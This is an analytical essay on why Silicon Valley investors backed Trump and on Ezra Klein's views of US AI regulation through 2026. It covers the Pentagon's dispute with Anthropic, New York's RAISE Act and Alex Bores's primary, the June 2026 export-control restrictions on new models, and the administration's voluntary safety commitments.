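This explanation has two problems. Klein's main source for the executives' anger is Andreessen himself. Klein quotes his claim that several companies thought they were hours away from violent riots by their own staff, but doesn't test it. Also, if the trouble began in 2013, it did not stop Andreessen from supporting Hillary Clinton in 2016. Anger at employees may explain why he was ready to leave the Democrats, but not why he left in 2024.

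The account also fits some people better than others. Mark Zuckerberg runs a company with a very large workforce, and after the election he ended Meta's diversity programmes and third-party fact-checking, roughly as Klein's theory would suggest. Klein also portrays Zuckerberg as very sensitive to public mood, which is a less flattering explanation than anger. Several people on Sacks's July 2024 list are investors, whose firms employ far fewer people.

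In the same column, Klein wrote that the Democrats had an attention problem, not the media problem many of them described, because they still expected the press to deliver an audience that Trump, Vance and Musk won for themselves. Biden gave few interviews and made little news, partly because of his age and partly by design, since Democrats believed that fear of Trump would hold their coalition together. Klein also thought Democrats had failed to notice how much Silicon Valley's support had changed Trump's image, from a representative of the past in 2016 to a sign of the future.

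### Money, power and access

Many on the left think all this takes the investors too much at their word. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, has argued that Klein is too friendly to the technology industry. Klein replies to such critics that Democrats must face their own failures.

Klein's January 2025 column gives the critics some support, because it dwells on the executives' feelings and hardly mentions what they stood to gain from lower taxes or lighter regulation under Trump. But Klein does say they wanted to "take back control" from their workers, which is a claim about power. A Democratic failure can also be real even if the people complaining about it have selfish reasons.

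Techdirt argues that the investors backed Trump because he gave them access. In the July podcast, Horowitz complained that he and Andreessen had tried to meet Biden and failed. They had also asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had even enlisted his former office mate at MIT. Trump had a three-hour dinner with them at his golf club in New Jersey about ten days before the podcast. Techdirt also quotes the investor Jason Calacanis. When the journalist Tim Miller asked him why the industry was so upset with Biden, Calacanis replied, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He added that business people like transactions and will put up with some humiliation if it gets them access.

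Calacanis was explaining other people's motives, and he was only half right about Andreessen and Horowitz. They had met the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary, which was more access than almost any other business in the country had. But they had no access to the president or the regulator they most wanted to see. Their access grew considerably after the election. Andreessen told Weiss that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where he helped interview candidates for government jobs.

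Andreessen has come close to accepting the charge about power. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, Weiss asked him whether he was a turncoat or a man who had left a corrupt old oligarchy for a new one, and he said "Both". (The Free Press discloses that Andreessen was an early investor.) He believes every society is an oligarchy, so he probably saw this as less of an admission than his critics would.

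The argument about money can rest on public statements, because Andreessen named a tax as the deciding factor. He and Horowitz would say that the tax threatened every founder, not just themselves. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published eleven days before the endorsement, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared that their political work was "entirely focused" on defending start-ups. Techdirt finds this hard to reconcile with Andreessen's long service on Meta's board. Klein notes, however, that the industry depends on immigrant labour, so backing Trump also carried commercial risks.

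Techdirt's strongest evidence comes from 2026. It reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to switch off two of its most capable models and had OpenAI limit the release of another, which went further than anything Biden did. Techdirt found no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted their choice. If fear of government control over AI had driven them to Trump, one would expect them to object. But their public silence is weak evidence, because they could raise objections with the White House privately, and others in the tech right did resist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks and Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump in May not to sign an order creating government tests for advanced models. That suggests AI policy matters to at least some of them for its own sake.

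Access and policy are also hard to separate as motives. Calacanis said the point of gaining access was to change the rules.

### What would separate the explanations

The dates of Andreessen's donations would help show why he backed Trump. The Free Press reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs (campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums). If he had promised any of it before May 2024, the meetings cannot have been the cause. If he decided only after the dinner in early July, access looks more important, although the two men also discussed Trump's promise to repeal the Biden AI order at that dinner.

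Private messages or board papers from before 2024 would be much better evidence of the executives' anger than interviews given after Trump had won, when it was safe, and even fashionable, to complain about one's staff. The employee donations of 2024 do not help much either, because staff had favoured Democrats long before any of their bosses turned to Trump.

Records of the meetings would be the best test of Andreessen's story. The White House (2023) listed the officials who attended its meeting with AI chief executives in May 2023. A similar list for May 2024 would show whom to ask, but not what they said. Notes taken at the time would be stronger evidence, and Andreessen or Horowitz may have some, since Andreessen called his quotation about classified physics "verbatim".

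## What Klein thought the turn meant for AI oversight

### A new culture in Washington

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that people at such conferences tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" about new technology. Three weeks later, Klein played the clip to Ben Buchanan on The Ezra Klein Show. Biden's officials had worried about what could go wrong, and Klein thought the speech signalled that a different culture had arrived in government, one that would fix failures after they happened instead of guarding against them.

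Buchanan saw less of a break. He agreed with much of the speech, including Vance's wish to keep America ahead and his promise to give workers a seat at the table, a phrase Biden had also used. He conceded a difference in culture but denied that safety and opportunity are fundamentally in tension. He said the new administration had given itself six months to settle its AI policy and that people should judge it on what it did.

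Klein also agreed with Vance's point in the speech that people talk too little about what AI could do for them, and added that governments were not preparing for those benefits. If AI proposed many more promising drugs, for example, the delay would move to the trials, where researchers already struggle to find enough animals and human volunteers.

Klein also gave the tech right some credit. He told Buchanan that Musk, Sacks, Andreessen and Vance had spent a lot of time thinking about AI and had "considered very unusual thoughts about it", while Democrats were sometimes too constrained by their institutions to do the same. People from several factions of the right had been telling him that Musk's cuts to federal agencies would at least clear the way for a government that could use AI. Klein doubted this was the purpose of the cuts but agreed that the government was too slow.

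Near the end, Klein asked Buchanan, "Is this policy debate about anything?" Biden's officials had left nearly everything voluntary, yet Andreessen was attacking them as if they had tried to stop the technology. Buchanan answered that one can see a technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He made an exception for export controls on advanced chips, which he thought had given the United States more time. He also said Trump's officials would have to decide whether the voluntary testing arrangements should someday become mandatory.

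Klein asked a good question, because the rules in force in early 2025 were hardly worth such a quarrel. The two sides disagreed much more about future rules and who would be allowed to write them.

### Fast, safe and "ours"

In December 2025, after most of a year of Trump's policy, Klein said on The Last Invention, according to StationLM's transcript, that policymakers describe three goals for AI: "Make it fast, make it safe, make it ours." He thought the third always dominates. In his account, officials have decided that AI will be safe only if America controls it and China does not, so America must move fast to get control first. He thought company leaders reason in much the same way. They may care deeply about safety, but they persuade themselves that they have to win the race before they can do anything about it.

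He also thought AI was splitting the parties "in a fairly traditional way". Populists such as the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders sounded alike, but in practice Democrats were more comfortable with regulation and Republicans tended to oppose it. He described the Democratic approach as fairly light, an effort to build machinery that would let rules "snap into force" if the country needed them. Klein had expected more continuity between Biden and Trump than he found, and he cited preemption and the sale of advanced chips to China as examples of the change.

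Trump was pushing to preempt state AI laws but had not yet succeeded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a long moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. The order put pressure on states but could not repeal their laws. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress, gave much the same account in another Klein interview, *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026). He believed Trump had aimed the order partly at his bill.

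The Senate vote also suggests that Klein overstated the difference between the parties on AI regulation. Almost every Republican senator voted against the moratorium, so "deregulatory" describes Trump's White House better than his party. Bores told Klein in April 2026 that Republican, Democratic and independent voters still held fairly similar views on AI, and that the issue had stayed unpolarised for longer than he expected.

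Klein argued on The Last Invention that a society learns to govern AI by dealing with nearer problems first, such as whether children should have unregulated AI companions. This gave him another reason to care about preemption, although he did not spell out the connection. If he is right, blocking state laws slows that learning even when the laws are mediocre, because state legislators were getting most of the practice. The investors can reasonably reply that fifty sets of rules would be harder on a start-up than on Google, but that argument is much weaker while Congress passes no national rules.

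On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Later that month, in his column *The Trump 'vibe shift' peaked a long time ago* (2025), Klein cited the sales as evidence that Trump's plan to isolate China had been short-lived.

The sales are also evidence against Klein's claim that "ours" always wins. A government that put beating China above everything else would be unlikely to sell it the most important input. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would be consistent with the claim, but Klein did not take that view. He said Trump was "easily swayed by corporate leaders". This seems the better explanation, and it fits his earlier point to Buchanan that AI companies wanted the export controls and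 chip companies did not.

### Alex Bores and Leading the Future

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws in any large state. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Two stronger provisions were removed before the bill became law. One would have stopped a company from releasing a model that failed the company's own safety test, and the other would have required third-party audits. Klein called the result "a pretty soft bill". Bores said it was the strongest in the country and that this embarrassed him.

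The law nonetheless made Bores the main target of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose large donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which amused Klein because Lonsdale was one of the donors. Klein objected more seriously that the donors wanted to punish anyone who regulated their industry in a way they disliked. Bores said they hoped to "make an example" of him so that other politicians would avoid the subject.

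Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores told Klein that if the donors meant this, they would be backing him, since he was running for Congress to write such rules. But a donor can want national rules without wanting Bores's rules, so the spending doesn't prove that the group opposes all regulation.

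Klein worried that a politician who wanted to regulate AI would soon need their own "AI patron". Bores in effect had one, since Brown and colleagues report that groups partly funded by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent more than $10 million to help him, and that an Anthropic investor pledged another $3.5 million. Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. His fellow legislator Micah Lasher led by 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores's supporters had outspent the super PAC, and Lasher had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, as the headline of NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* indicates, so the result is hard to credit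 to the super PAC alone. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against treating the result as a simple victory for AI money, or as a sign that candidates would now avoid pro-safety positions.

The national figures support the same conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on that year's elections by late June, with very little to show for it across 35 races. Groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, and groups that favour faster development had spent $22 million. Klein's fear may still prove right in a way that election results cannot show. If the attacks on Bores worked as he says their funders intended, other legislators would hold back bills they might otherwise have introduced. Bores told Klein that members of Congress were watching his race for this reason.

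### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Klein had already seen the Trump administration depart from deregulation in its treatment of one AI company. At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was ending the military's contract with Anthropic and intended to label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar its technology from military supply chains. The government had previously used the label for foreign companies such as China's Huawei, but Klein said it had never used it for an American one.

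In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), Klein discussed the dispute with Dean Ball, the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan. By Ball's account, Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the military use Claude on classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration expanded the contract in 2025 on the same terms. Later that year a new Pentagon official, Emil Michael, objected to a supplier setting any such restrictions. As Klein understood it, the talks collapsed over surveillance, when Michael asked Anthropic to drop a clause against using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk. American law often does not count the analysis of purchased data as surveillance.

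Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Ball had some sympathy with this. He thought political leaders should decide when autonomous weapons are ready, and that the Pentagon could properly refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from somebody else. But Hegseth also claimed the power to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Ball called this threat an attempt at "corporate murder" and doubted the law gave Hegseth that power.

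Klein wondered why the tech right went along with it. His theory was that many of them had been radicalised when their own employees objected to working with the Pentagon, and that they now feared Anthropic's example would encourage staff at other AI companies to make demands again. He described Andreessen as "very afraid" of this. He thought disbelief in powerful AI could not be the reason, because Musk, Andreessen and Sacks all take the possibility seriously.

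This theory extends Klein's earlier explanation of why executives turned to Trump. It also bears on oversight, because top researchers may be one of the stronger checks on AI companies where there are few laws. Ball said that these researchers have enormous leverage because every laboratory wants to hire them. Klein offered the theory only as his own reading and did not claim that Andreessen had any part in Hegseth's decision. Ball suggested a more mundane possibility, that months of bitter negotiation had left both sides with grudges and no trust.

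Klein took a practical lesson from the dispute, telling Ball that the government should be slower to use AI on its citizens than private companies are to adopt it, because a government can imprison people and try to destroy companies. Ball, a libertarian from Trump's White House who usually opposes restrictions on AI, agreed. Their views on this question were closer to each other's than to the Pentagon's.

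### The restrictions of June 2026

Horowitz had set out the tech right's alternative to early rules in the July 2024 podcast that Techdirt quotes. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said. He compared regulating in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour.

In 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that criminals could use it to attack critical computer networks. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the government's response. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the framework.

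Within two weeks, the government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). On 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, only government-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

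OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that criticism of the White House was mounting within days.

Klein predicted that a government that left companies unchecked would face a frightening failure, and then a public that demanded harsh rules in a hurry. The haste of the June restrictions supports him rather well, since officials imposed them before finishing the framework that would have made them more orderly. But no disaster had occurred. Officials acted on a company's warning about what its model could do, and there is little sign that public fear pushed them to act. The restrictions also fell far short of shutting AI down, and officials began to relax them within about two weeks.

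The episode fits Horowitz's rule at least as well, since the government waited for a specific danger and then acted on it. But it also shows the rule's weakness, which is that officials who prepare nothing until a danger appears have to use whatever powers they already have. Here they used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, to deal with a model that Americans could misuse too.

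The choice of tool also fits Klein's remark about "ours", since officials began by excluding foreigners. A grudge against Anthropic may have played a part. O'Brien quotes Sacks complaining that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". But the administration also restricted OpenAI, and Brockman is a major Trump donor, so a grudge cannot be the whole explanation. Worry about hacking was probably the main reason.

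### Guardrails without regulation

The administration's policy in the months that followed was harder to classify:

- **22 September.** Trump told the United Nations that America "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, in a speech quoted by Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*.
- **29 September.** Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).
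- **4 October.** He announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
- **November.** He said "I don't mind guardrails", as Reuters reported, so long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".
- **3 December.** The White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), added that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

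Very little of this looks like the clampdown Klein predicted. The commitments are voluntary, like most of Biden's. Still, Trump's officials obtained a promise of outside audits, which New York's legislators had dropped from the RAISE Act. That is more than one would have expected from Vance's speech in Paris. Klein's picture of a government that deals with failures only after they happen fairly described 2025 but was too simple by the end of 2026.

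Sacks, at least, had not changed his mind. In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was seeking rules that would suit itself. Andreessen made essentially the same complaint in 2024 about a government-protected cartel. The complaint deserves a hearing because big companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but it concerns the design of rules and does not show that the dangers are invented.

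Klein's best evidence is the public mood. In April he told Bores that he saw "a pretty powerful AI backlash rising". He cited polls showing more Americans worried than enthusiastic about AI, local opposition to data centres, and people celebrating online after violent attacks on Sam Altman's home. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed real regulation.

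However, this backlash also began without an accident. Bores traced it to worries about jobs, children and electricity bills, to memories of social media, and to a feeling that people had no say. Some of it could have arisen even under stricter safety rules, since testing a model for dangerous abilities does not help a worker it replaces. Klein also set no date for his forecast, so a year without a shutdown is only weak evidence against it.
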